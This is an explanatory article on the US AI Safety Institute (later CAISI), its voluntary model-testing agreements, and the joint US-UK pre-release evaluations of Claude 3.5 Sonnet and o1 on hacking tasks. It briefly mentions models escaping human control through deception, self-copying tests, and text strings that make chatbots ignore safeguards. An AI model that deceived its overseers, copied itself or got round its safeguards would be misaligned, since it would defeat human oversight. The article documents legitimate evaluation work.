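# The US AI Safety Institute's voluntary testing agreements and its 2025 recasting as CAISI

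## What was the US AI Safety Institute, and what was it allowed to do?

The US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) was a small government office that tested advanced AI models and wrote guidance on managing their dangers. The Biden administration announced it in November 2023 and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a non-regulatory measurement laboratory in the Commerce Department. In August 2024 two leading AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to give the institute access to their new models before public release. No law required them to, and the institute had no power to hold back a model it thought dangerous. The Trump administration renamed the office the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and gave it a narrower mission centred on security. Since autumn 2026 it has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards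 for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

### Why governments wanted to test models before release

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. In mid-2023 the frontier models were OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2 and Google's PaLM 2, which newer models have since overtaken. A developer trains such a model on a very large and varied body of data, rather than for one job, and then tests it to find out what it can do. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, said in an interview at the Washington think tank CSIS, *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), that even some developers could not explain why models gave the answers they did, and that new abilities kept surprising them.

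Some of those abilities could do serious harm. President Biden's *Executive Order 14110*, signed on 30 October 2023, calls models with such abilities "dual-use foundation models". The term means roughly a large, general-purpose model that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The order gives three examples: a model might make it much easier for people without training to build or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, find and exploit software flaws automatically across a wide range of targets, or escape human control through deception.

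A model meets this definition even if its developer has added safeguards, meaning training and filters that make it refuse or block harmful requests. A chatbot that declines to discuss nerve agents still counts if the underlying model contains the relevant knowledge. Testers therefore have to measure what the model can do without safeguards and, separately, how reliably the safeguards block harmful requests.

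Kelly's interviewer, Gregory Allen, pointed out that companies already have a commercial reason to make their products safe, since customers prefer products that work safely. In defence of government testing, Kelly replied that protecting national security and public safety is a core job of government, and that laboratories and nonprofits were each producing their own best practices when the field needed one good standard. Kelly also argued that the government knows things the companies do not, because the defence and intelligence agencies have expertise in cyberattacks and the departments of Energy, Health and Homeland Security have expertise in biological risks. This last argument is probably the strongest, since a company that hires its own biologists and hackers still lacks what an intelligence agency knows.

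Testing a model before release is useful because its developer can still fix it or decide not to release it.

### The 2023 voluntary commitments

The companies made their first promises on testing before the institute existed. On 21 July 2023, seven of them (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* contains the full text. Commitments that mention particular models apply only to those more powerful overall than any model on the market at the time.

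The first commitment, to "internal and external red-teaming", matters most here. Red-teaming means attacking a model on purpose to find its flaws, and the companies promised to have both their own staff and outsiders do it. They would examine biological, chemical and radiological risks, hacking, what a model can do once connected to tools or physical systems, whether it can copy itself, and social harms such as bias. The companies also promised to share information about dangers with governments and one another, protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They would also mark AI-generated images and sound, publish reports on each major new model, study social risks, and use AI to work on problems such as cancer and climate change.

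Until then the seven companies had never all agreed to let outside experts test their systems before release, according to KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems*. Bruce Reed, the White House deputy chief of staff who managed AI policy, called the commitments "a bridge to where we need to go". The companies said they intended to keep to them until regulation on the same subjects came into force. By August 2024 sixteen companies had signed up, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*.

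Ee and O'Brien pointed out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that the companies had promised to test their models without explaining how red-team results would affect the decision to release them. The companies also had not made clear whether outsiders would see the version to be released or an earlier one that further training might change. A company could therefore test a model, find something alarming and release it anyway without breaking its promise to test. Ee and O'Brien also thought it unclear how much force such promises would have without legislation.

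The text also names no government body as a tester. Kelly later cited the commitments as part of the companies' agreement to let the US government test their models. That is a generous reading, since the text's "independent domain experts" could equally be hired consultants. Allen recalled wondering, when the commitments came out, who in the government was even qualified to do the testing.

### An institute inside a measurement laboratory

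On 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed the executive order, the Department of Commerce (2023) announced that it would establish the institute through NIST. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was then in Britain with Vice President Kamala Harris for the AI Safety Summit. The announcement included a plan to work with Britain's AI Safety Institute (UK AISI).

The new office was to support the work that Biden had just given the Commerce Department. His order gave NIST 270 days to write guidelines for developing AI safely, including two supplements on generative AI to its existing guides on AI risk and secure software. NIST also had to start work on benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, especially in hacking and biology, write procedures for developers to red-team their own models, and help make testing environments available. The passage that sets these tasks names NIST but not a safety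 institute, and it does not require any company to hand over a model. The order did require developers to report large training runs and their own red-team results, but a different part of the Commerce Department, the Bureau of Industry and Security, was responsible for that.

The choice of NIST determined what kind of body the institute would be. The U.S. Code's *Establishment, functions, and activities* (2024) describes NIST as a "science, engineering, technology, and measurement laboratory". Congress founded it in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards. It maintains the national standards of measurement, sells reference materials that other laboratories use to check their results, and runs comparative tests of technology. In *Balancing Knowledge and Governance*, testimony to Congress from 2023, Elham Tabassi, who led NIST's programme on trustworthy AI, said that NIST had evaluated fingerprint-matching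 systems since the 1960s. Tabassi called NIST a "non-regulatory agency" and stressed that its main product in the field, the AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, was voluntary. The framework is a guide that any organisation may use to find and reduce the risks of its AI systems.

The statute confirms Tabassi's account. NIST's published copy of the provision on its powers lists thirteen functions and twenty-two supporting activities. NIST may develop methods of testing, advise government and industry on technical problems, help establish voluntary standards, and enter into contracts, including arrangements for joint research. None of these powers allows it to license a product, inspect a company against its will, or fine anyone. So the institute could test an unreleased model if the developer agreed, and could tell the developer what it had found, but the developer decided whether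 to release the model.

Kelly argued that the office had to be nimble because the technology was new and moved fast, and that this was one reason it was "not a regulatory organization". Kelly also argued that companies would be eager to work with it because a serious accident would hurt them too. Voluntary guidance can also influence AI companies through their customers. Allen gave the example of a bank's chief technology officer who reads the institute's guidance and asks an AI supplier to show that it follows it. Kelly agreed, and added that the government is itself a potential buyer. But this pressure works only on a company that fears losing the sale. The European Union's AI Office also works on safety, but it has a law to enforce, the EU AI Act.

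Another weakness was that Congress had never written the institute into law. Because one administration had created it on its own authority, the next could reshape it in the same way. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* calls on Congress to authorise such an agency permanently, with proper funding and well-paid, nonpartisan experts.

### Tasks, people and money

Frontier models were the US AI Safety Institute's priority from the start, but the Commerce Department's founding announcement gave it a broader brief. The institute would help write standards for testing AI models and keeping them safe and secure, work out how to identify AI-generated images and text, and give researchers places to study new risks. The law firm Akin Gump's summary, *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), also lists work on algorithmic discrimination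 and privacy.

Raimondo named Kelly as director and Tabassi as chief technology officer in February 2024, according to FedScoop. Kelly came from the White House National Economic Council and had been, by Kelly's own account, one of the driving forces behind the executive order. Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Announces New Leadership of US AI Safety Institute* (2024) lists five more appointments, made on 16 April. The best known was Paul Christiano, who became head of AI safety. Christiano had run OpenAI's team working on aligning language models and had co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. Hires like this mattered a good deal because the institute had no power to compel anyone, so companies had to believe that its testers would tell them something they did not already know.

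The institute was short of money. The 2024 federal budget included up to $10 million to set it up, which Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Funding* describes as a "down payment". Senators who supported the funding said in a letter published by Senator Todd Young's office that they expected NIST to spend it on staff, testing environments, joint research and coordination with industry. NIST's overall budget fell by more than 10 per cent that same year, according to *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (2025), a memo from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. By comparison, Allen put the British institute's budget at £50 million (about $65 million) a year and said it already had dozens of technical staff.

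NIST gathered a consortium of companies, universities and civil society groups to help the institute. The consortium had 280 members by July 2024 and ran task forces on subjects such as biosecurity and safeguards. The institute also opened an office in the San Francisco area, close to the leading developers.

In May 2024 the institute published a strategic vision based on two principles, which NIST summarised as "beneficial AI depends on safety" and "safety depends on science". Kelly thought nobody yet knew how to test these models well or which safeguards worked best, so the institute would do research, testing and guidance together and use each to correct the others. Kelly also said it would look at any model that showed a substantial jump in ability, whatever its size, because smaller and more efficient models were already doing surprisingly well on scientific tests. The executive order's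 reporting duty, by contrast, applied for the time being to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, about ten times as many as most models then on the market had needed.

The institute published its first large piece of guidance on 26 July 2024, a draft on how developers should prevent deliberate misuse of their models, with seven objectives and twenty-one recommended practices. It had not yet started testing models. Five days later, Kelly said the institute was "excited to begin" testing frontier models before release in the months ahead. It had experts and plans, but it still needed companies to give it access to their models.

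### The three names and the main dates

The office has stayed inside NIST throughout. Its third name reflects a change of vocabulary, not a new kind of machine. In 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", and NASA hurried to alter its communications and digital systems in response (Dinner, 2026, *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself*).

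- 21 July 2023: seven companies made the voluntary commitments to the White House.
- 30 October 2023: Biden signed Executive Order 14110.
- 1 November 2023: the Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), the first name.
- 29 August 2024: the institute announced its agreements with both companies in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*.
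- Late 2024: the US and UK institutes published their first joint tests of unreleased models.
- January 2025: Trump revoked Executive Order 14110.
- 3 June 2025: Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the second name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an event covered in ARI's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025).
- 5 May 2026: CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*.
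- June 2026: Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary, classified review of advanced models. In the same month the Commerce Department used export controls to block two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, with CAISI only on the edge of the decision, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.
- Late September 2026: Trump announced a voluntary safety pact with AI companies and the official switch to "super intelligence", both reported in TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026).
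- Autumn 2026: the office took its third and present name, which heads its own web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

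## What did the companies agree to?

On 29 August 2024, NIST announced that OpenAI and Anthropic had each signed a memorandum of understanding (MOU) with the US AI Safety Institute. An MOU is a written statement of how two parties intend to cooperate, and courts will not usually enforce one. Neither text is public, so outsiders know about the terms only from NIST's few-paragraph announcement, remarks by officials and the companies, and how the testing later went.

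The two agreements were already a year old in September 2025, though some later accounts date them to that month. The mistake probably comes from blog posts that Anthropic and OpenAI published that month about security improvements from the testing, which NIST publicised on 25 September.

### The terms NIST announced

Under its main term, each MOU "establishes the framework" for the institute to get access to a company's major new models before their public release and to keep that access afterwards. This was a real advance on 2023, when the companies promised outside testing without naming a tester. FedScoop also judged that the agreements went deeper than those earlier commitments. Access after release is useful because developers update their models and connect them to new tools, and users find unforeseen ways around the safeguards.

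The wording leaves much unspecified, though. A "framework" for access sounds like an agreement to work out the details model by model. NIST also didn't define a "major" model or say who decides which models qualify. A company that considered a new version a minor update could withhold it without clearly violating the agreement.

The institute and the companies also agreed to work together on research into how to measure a model's abilities and risks and how to reduce those risks. In the summer of 2024, this may have been nearly as useful to the institute as access to the models. Kelly had said that nobody yet knew how to test frontier models well, and the developers had the most practice. A tester who presents a task badly may wrongly conclude that a model cannot do it, and the model's developers are well placed to spot the error. NIST described the work as exploratory and said it covered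 "a range of risk areas", which it did not list.

The institute also planned to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements, in close collaboration with UK AISI. FedScoop noted that the two institutes already had an MOU meant to bring their testing methods closer together. NIST's announcement contains no promise by either company to act on the feedback, or even to respond to it before releasing the model.

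In September 2026 the White House wanted the US government to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the UK AI Security Institute saw them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The stated reason was that "they're American companies". It is not publicly known whether the MOUs ever entitled the British institute to see a model at the same time as its American counterpart.

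### The terms nobody outside has seen

NIST declined to release the MOUs, with a spokesperson citing "commercial sensitivities" (Nextgov/FCW, *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing*). No text appears to have come out since. The nonprofit Protect Democracy has sued under the Freedom of Information Act for a later, separate document, the government's 2026 framework for reviewing models. The government's first release was 132 pages, nearly all of them redacted (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The administration then declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with the nonprofit (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

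Some of the secrecy about the MOUs is easy to defend, because publishing any release dates or details of how a company guards its unreleased models would help competitors and thieves. But clauses such as a notice period or who may publish results determine how useful such an agreement is, and it is hard to see what commercial harm would follow from making them public. NIST could have published those clauses and blacked out the rest.

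NIST's announcement gives no minimum length for access before release. An institute that received a model two days before launch would have had access "prior to" its release, as would one that received it two months before. Testers may need weeks to find out what a model can do, and the developer then needs time to fix any problems they find. The June 2026 executive order does specify a period for its own voluntary review, a window of up to 30 days before a model goes to trusted partners, according to Quartz (2026).

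The depth of access is just as vague. NIST did not specify whether testers would only type questions into the finished product or could also run a version without safeguards, read the model's private reasoning, or train it further to see what emerges. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntary work that began as consultations and grew into access to the company's systems at various stages of development. This is good evidence of what Anthropic chose to allow, but it doesn't establish that the company was obliged to allow it.

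The public record doesn't show who may publish the results, or whether a company can stop or edit a report on its own model. The institute published some results, beginning with the joint tests of late 2024, so the MOUs cannot have banned publication entirely. The clearest restriction known since then came from the government. In June 2026, Trump administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while it implemented the new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed by Gizmodo.

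The institute presumably also owed the companies some duty of confidentiality, but its extent is unknown. The extent would matter a great deal if, for example, testers found a flaw in one company's model that a competitor's model probably shared, and the agreement stopped them from warning the competitor.

NIST gave no end date for the agreements and no notice period for leaving them. It had presented the evaluations as building on Executive Order 14110, but both the agreements and the evaluations continued after Trump revoked the order. A company that skipped a test, or released its model during one, would have faced embarrassment and perhaps complaints, but no public statement describes a penalty.

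### A memorandum instead of a contract

NIST had a firmer option, the cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), which Congress has let federal laboratories sign with companies and other outside bodies since 1986. Under section 3710a in govinfo's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, the laboratory contributes staff, services, equipment or other resources, but no money, and the company contributes money or other resources towards a specified piece of research.

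NIST's standard template for an agreement with one company, the *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement* (2018), takes effect when all the parties have signed and sets out the work in an attached research plan. NIST also requires every organisation that joins its AI consortium to sign a consortium version. As far as anyone can tell, a university that wanted to help write guidance therefore had to sign a more formal document than a company handing over an unreleased frontier model.

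Federal law sets some of the terms of a CRADA. The laboratory may not disclose trade secrets or confidential business information that it obtains from the company. For up to five years, it may also withhold results of the joint work that would have counted as confidential had they come from the company, even if someone requests them under the Freedom of Information Act. The company keeps any invention that its own employees make alone, and the government normally gets a free licence to use it. If the company breaks a promise to manufacture in the United States, the government can in exceptional cases override the company's exclusive licence to an invention from the project and let somebody else use it. The company can challenge that decision in court.

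The rule on results matters for model testing. Suppose a government tester discovers a string of text that makes a chatbot ignore its safeguards. Because the government found the string, it is not a secret obtained from the company. Under a CRADA, NIST could probably still keep it confidential for five years. Under an ordinary MOU, NIST would need some other legal ground for refusing to disclose it.

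Under a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), the parties could have set a minimum testing period or a notice period for leaving, and either side would then have had a much better case for holding the other to those terms. A CRADA still would not have turned the institute into a regulator, because no company has to enter one and the sanction in the statute concerns inventions, which is little help when a developer stops sending models.

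Calling the agreements "memorandums of understanding" does not quite settle their legal status, because the statute defines a CRADA by what the parties do, whatever they call the document. An arrangement in which NIST supplies testers and a company supplies a model for joint research comes fairly close to that definition. The MOUs might invoke the statute, or they might state that they are not binding. The second seems more likely, since parties usually choose an MOU to avoid binding themselves, but only the texts could confirm it.

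### Why OpenAI and Anthropic signed

No law required the agreements, so the companies must have expected to gain something from them. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, said the institute's expertise would help the company test its models rigorously before wide release, according to Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024). In a 2025 post, Anthropic gave the same reason in more detail, citing what governments know about cybersecurity and intelligence analysis. Kelly had made the same argument, and Anthropic seems to have meant it.

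OpenAI also had a reputation to repair. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, revealed on 1 August 2024 that an agreement was in the works, four weeks before NIST announced it. Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access* connected the news to a bad few months for the company. Jan Leike, who had helped lead one of its safety teams, had resigned and complained publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then created a new safety group whose leaders included Altman, which prompted worries that the company would be policing itself. Letting a government body test the models was a good way to address that worry and required little of OpenAI.

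When NIST announced the agreements, Altman also wrote, "For many reasons, we think it's important that this happens at the national level," according to SC Media. SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large AI models, was then awaiting Governor Gavin Newsom's signature. OpenAI, Google and Meta had written to California lawmakers with concerns about it. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* took Altman's remark as a dig at the bill and noted that companies would face penalties for breaking the state law but not for breaking a voluntary MOU. Newsom vetoed the bill a month later.

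Altman did not list the "many reasons", so any account of the motive is partly a guess. There is a reasonable case for testing at the national level, since the federal agencies have the expertise and fifty states could hardly each build a testing laboratory, but it doesn't settle whether testing should be compulsory. In August 2024 the national option was voluntary, which was surely part of its appeal to a company with misgivings about SB 1047.

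### The agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026 CAISI, as the institute was by then called, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It also disclosed that it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships. A spokesperson confirmed that those with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing under "updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Nobody gave a date for the renegotiation, but it must have finished after the Trump administration released its AI strategy, America's AI Action Plan, in July 2025, because CAISI linked the new terms to that plan.

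The basic terms stayed the same, with testing before and after release and some joint research, but the purpose changed. In 2024 NIST had written about safety research and trustworthy AI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* focuses on national security and does not contain the word "safety". CAISI still wanted to help companies make voluntary improvements to their products. It also wanted the government to understand what AI can do and how the international competition stands, and tests can serve that purpose even if nobody fixes the flaws they find.

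In its 2026 announcement, NIST was more open than in the previous one about what testers receive. It said developers "frequently" give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. Testers need these versions to measure a model's full abilities, but supplying them is a considerable concession, because anyone who stole one would face few or no safeguards. The word "frequently" implies that companies don't always supply them. NIST did not explain whether the agreements require companies to do so, or who decides when a company may hold a version back.

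The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported this as a settled plan for all three companies' models, though NIST had written only that the agreements "support" it. Classified testing lets officials ask questions based on secret information, such as details about weapons, that they could never type into a company's public website. Evaluators from other parts of the government may take part, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group of AI and national security experts that CAISI convenes. This is much closer to the testing Kelly had argued for in 2024. But the public will probably learn less, because officials cannot publish what is classified.

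NIST added that the parties had drafted the agreements to be flexible enough to keep up with advances in AI. This may explain why the government stayed with MOUs for OpenAI and Anthropic, because a detailed testing contract signed in 2024 would have needed rewriting several times by 2026. But loose wording also makes it easier for a party to meet the terms of an agreement while neglecting its purpose.

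By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. Developers were therefore sharing models before release, though no law required them to. But NIST did not say how many major models came out without a test, so it is hard to judge how fully the companies kept their promises.

Microsoft explained its decision in a blog post, calling such agreements essential to building trust in advanced AI and arguing that testing must become more rigorous as models become more capable, according to a report on longform.social. The timing suggests another possible motive. Axios noted that news had come out a day before the announcement that the administration was considering executive action on AI, including government clearance of new models before release. As in August 2024, the prospect of stricter rules made a voluntary agreement look more attractive.

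### Who had signed by the summer of 2026

| Developer | Agreement announced | Position in late June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 29 August 2024 | In force, renegotiated |
| Anthropic | 29 August 2024 | In force, renegotiated |
| Google DeepMind | 5 May 2026 | In force |
| Microsoft | 5 May 2026 | In force |
| xAI | 5 May 2026 | In force |
| Meta | None | In talks |

The agreements were voluntary, and Meta was the only major American developer that had not signed one. The administration was pressing it to submit its models for review, according to Reuters' *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise* (2026), which relayed a New York Times story based on four unnamed people. Meta spokesperson Francis Brennan told the Times that the company was still working through the details and hoped to sign soon.

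Meta's absence also mattered more than it would have a few years earlier. The company had long released its Llama models openly, so the government could download and test them once they were out. But Muse Spark, a model Meta released in April 2026, is proprietary, as Quartz noted, and testers need the company's help to examine anything beyond the public version.

Whether Meta was the only major company without an agreement depends on which companies count as major. Amazon and Inflection had both joined the White House commitments of July 2023, but neither was among the five companies with agreements. xAI was among the five, although it was not one of the seven companies that first joined the White House commitments.

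## How did the joint tests with the UK institute work, and what did they find?

The American and British institutes published their first joint results less than three months after NIST announced its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Their report on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out on 19 November 2024, and their report on OpenAI's o1 followed on 18 December. Far more capable models have since replaced both, but the reports are detailed enough to show what a government test of an unreleased model involved and how far readers can rely on its results.

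### The agreement between the two governments

The institutes had planned to work together before either company signed an agreement. On 1 April 2024, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Britain's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, signed a memorandum of understanding between their governments. It took effect immediately, according to the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) summarises the memorandum's main points.

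The institutes intended to develop a shared approach to testing, do research together, exchange information and explore staff exchanges. Their one concrete target, at least one joint test "on a publicly accessible model", was modest because anyone can use such a model. After the August agreements with the companies, the institutes went further than promised and ran both of their published joint tests before the models were released.

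They also planned to share information only as far as national laws and "contracts" allowed, so a company could presumably still limit what one institute passed on to the other.

The institutes ran their tests separately, each on its own tasks, then helped each other improve their methods and interpret the findings. In hacking, for example, US AISI used 40 public challenges and UK AISI used a separate set of 47. Together, the sets covered a wider range of tasks, but neither institute repeated the other's measurements to check them.

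### From first access to final report

In both cases the testers had what they called a "limited period" of access before release. They did not publish the number of days. US AISI and UK AISI described the procedure in their report on Sonnet, and it was much the same for o1:

1. Staff ran trial versions of the tests on a "development set" of practice tasks. They read through the results for faults that might make the model look weaker than it was.
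2. They corrected the prompts and the software around the model.
3. They ran the full set of tests.
4. They reviewed the results and fixed any remaining faults. For Sonnet this meant correcting a few bugs in the tasks. For o1 they went back to the practice tasks, made more changes and ran the full set again.
5. They wrote up their findings and shared the first results with the developer before it released the model.

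Staff could use the practice tasks to improve their set-up without tuning it to the tasks that counted toward the results. Some preparation like this is necessary because the public will have months to learn how to get the best performance out of a model.

The developers saw the findings before the public did. The institutes published their report on Anthropic's upgraded Sonnet four weeks after its release on 22 October, and their report on OpenAI's o1 thirteen days after its release on 5 December.

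Some tests were question-and-answer, but many required the model to do something, such as break into a computer. A language model only produces text, so the testers built software that turned it into an agent, a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal. The software sent the model a prompt describing the task, the tools available and everything that had happened so far. The model replied with a proposed action, such as a command to run. The software then ran that command in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer where mistakes do no damage, and added the output to the next prompt. This repeated until the model finished the task or reached a set limit.

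In the US hacking tests, the model had a limit of 100 messages. It could use a command line, write and run Python programs, edit files and examine compiled software. Each challenge had a hidden "flag", usually a random string of characters. The model succeeded by finding and submitting the flag, so a computer could mark the results.

Experts from other agencies helped US AISI test o1. Specialists from the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) read transcripts of the hacking attempts and gave opinions on how hard and realistic the challenges were. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) provided experts for the biology tests, according to US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. Kelly had argued that the government could contribute knowledge the companies lacked,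 and bringing in these experts was an attempt to do that. The institutes published the models' scores but no separate account of what the experts concluded.

### Ten attempts and a point of comparison

For tasks where success is easy to check, the institutes mainly reported Pass@10, the share of tasks that a model solved at least once in ten attempts. Pass@10 suits hacking because an attacker can usually see whether an attempt has worked and try again if it hasn't. Pass@1, the average success rate on a single attempt, is a better measure of reliability.

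The two measures can differ a lot. If a model has a 10 per cent chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent.

The testers ran the same tasks on models that were already public. They compared the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the earlier version, released in June 2024, and with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. They compared o1 with all four of these models. If a new model does no better than one that anybody can already use, releasing it probably adds little danger.

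This reasoning is sound for a single release, but it can miss a gradual rise, because each new model may be only slightly better than the last. The rise in hacking ability has been steep. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, put models' average success on apprentice-level hacking tasks at 50 per cent, up from just over 10 per cent in early 2024. In February 2026 the British institute estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two newer models then beat that trend substantially, according to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

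The comparisons were also slightly uneven, because the testers had tuned their agent software particularly to the two Sonnet models. They did this to avoid missing any dangerous ability in the upgraded one, but it may have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage in that test.

### The main scores

| Test | Institute | Upgraded Sonnet | Best reference model | o1 | Best reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
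| 40 public hacking challenges | US | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Hacking tasks at "technical non-expert" level | UK | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| Hacking tasks at "apprentice" level | UK | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models | US | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering | UK | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning | UK | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

The hacking figures are Pass@10. Those for software engineering and general reasoning are average success rates on single attempts.

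### Hacking

US AISI took its 40 challenges from Cybench, a public collection that Stanford researchers assembled from four professional-level competitions. The fastest human team needed two minutes for the easiest challenge and almost 25 hours for the hardest. Sonnet solved 13 of the 40, one fewer than the best reference model, but the difference was well within the measurement error. o1 solved 18, while the two best reference models solved 14 each.

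In both tests, every model failed all 16 challenges that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes. This result is a rough guide to what the best models could do in late 2024, because competition times depend on the size and skill of the teams. The 100-message limit may also have lowered o1's score slightly, because o1 was still solving more challenges after the other models had mostly stopped improving.

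UK AISI took 15 of its 47 tasks from a public competition and had experts develop the other 32 privately. Experts also rated how much skill each task required. Most tasks required the skill of a "technical non-expert", such as a software engineer with little knowledge of security, or an "apprentice" with one to three years of professional security experience. Only two required the skill of a veteran expert, and none required that of a government hacking team, so the tests could not have found the upper limit of a much stronger model.

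Sonnet solved 90 per cent of the 29 non-expert tasks and 36 per cent of the 14 apprentice tasks, somewhat better than the June version on both. UK AISI then had a person give Sonnet hints or correct its course on three harder tasks it had failed. Sonnet found some of the flaws and at one point made a correct plan, but it still completed none of the three. The result was useful because real attackers would work alongside a model.

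On the same kind of tasks, o1 did no better than Sonnet. At apprentice level it scored 36 per cent and Sonnet scored 46 per cent. The o1 test had only 13 tasks at that level, so each was worth nearly 8 points and the gap comes to about one task. The report's opening summary gives o1's score as 46 per cent instead, and the report doesn't explain the difference. The 36 per cent figure also can't be a simple share of 13 tasks, since four would be 31 per cent and five would be 38. UK AISI judged that o1 performed within the margin of error of the best reference models.

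A model may have seen the answers to public challenges during training, so it could score well on them from memory. The private tasks were also meant to check for this. Sonnet did slightly worse on them, which is consistent with memorization, but there were too few private tasks to be sure.

### A worked example: 18 tasks against 14

o1's lead on the 40 public challenges was the most striking result in either report. Whether it was a real difference in ability depends on how one compares the models.

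Each challenge counts as 1 if the model solved it and 0 if it did not, and the score is the average. The standard error indicates how much this average would typically vary across different sets of 40 challenges of the same kind. If a model solves a share p of N challenges, the institutes calculate the standard error as √(p(1 − p)/(N − 1)).

- For o1, p is 18/40, or 0.45. The standard error is √(0.45 × 0.55/39), about 0.080, or 8.0 points.
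- For the best reference models, p is 14/40, or 0.35. The standard error is √(0.35 × 0.65/39), about 0.076, or 7.6 points.

If the two scores are independent, the standard error of the difference between them is √(8.0² + 7.6²), or about 11 points, which is larger than the 10-point difference itself. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −12 to +32 points, so the averages alone are weak evidence that the models differ.

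But the scores are not independent, because both models attempted the same challenges. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommended comparing models question by question in such cases. Models tend to do badly on the same questions, so if a test happens to contain many hard ones, both scores fall. Subtracting one score from the other removes much of this shared variation. The more strongly the models' results on individual questions correlate, the more precise the comparison. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives a related warning that one error bar per model is not generally enough to show which models differ.

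US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published the results for each task. o1 solved every challenge that any reference model solved, plus three that none of them did. Compared with either of the two best reference models, it was ahead on four challenges, behind on none and level on the other 36. Using these task-by-task differences reduces the standard error of o1's 10-point lead from about 11 points to 4.8. The lead is then slightly more than two standard errors, the usual rough threshold for taking a difference seriously.

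Even so, o1's whole lead rests on four challenges, which are too few for standard errors to be reliable. If the two models were equally good, each challenge that only one of them solved would be like a coin toss, and all four would favour o1 one time in sixteen. This is decent but not conclusive evidence that o1 was better.

The scoring also makes o1's advantage look larger than it was. A challenge counted as solved if a model succeeded at least once in ten attempts, a measure called Pass@10. Of the three challenges that only o1 solved, it succeeded in all ten attempts at one, three attempts at another and one attempt at the last. It also solved a web challenge only once in ten attempts, while three reference models solved it three, four and six times, yet Pass@10 scores all four models equally on that challenge. On Pass@1, which measures success on a single attempt, o1's overall lead shrinks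 to about 35 per cent against 30.

The three extra challenges were all in cryptography. One of them is the best evidence for a new ability, because o1 solved it every time and no other model ever did. The institutes reasonably judged o1 to be largely on a par with the reference models, except for additional capabilities in cryptography challenges.

### Biology

US AISI tested both models on LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical biological research. It used five of the eight parts, which had 1,166 questions on DNA and protein sequences, the steps of molecular cloning, laboratory protocols, and the figures and tables in research papers. The benchmark's creators had also collected answers from biologists with doctorates, so US AISI could compare the models with human experts.

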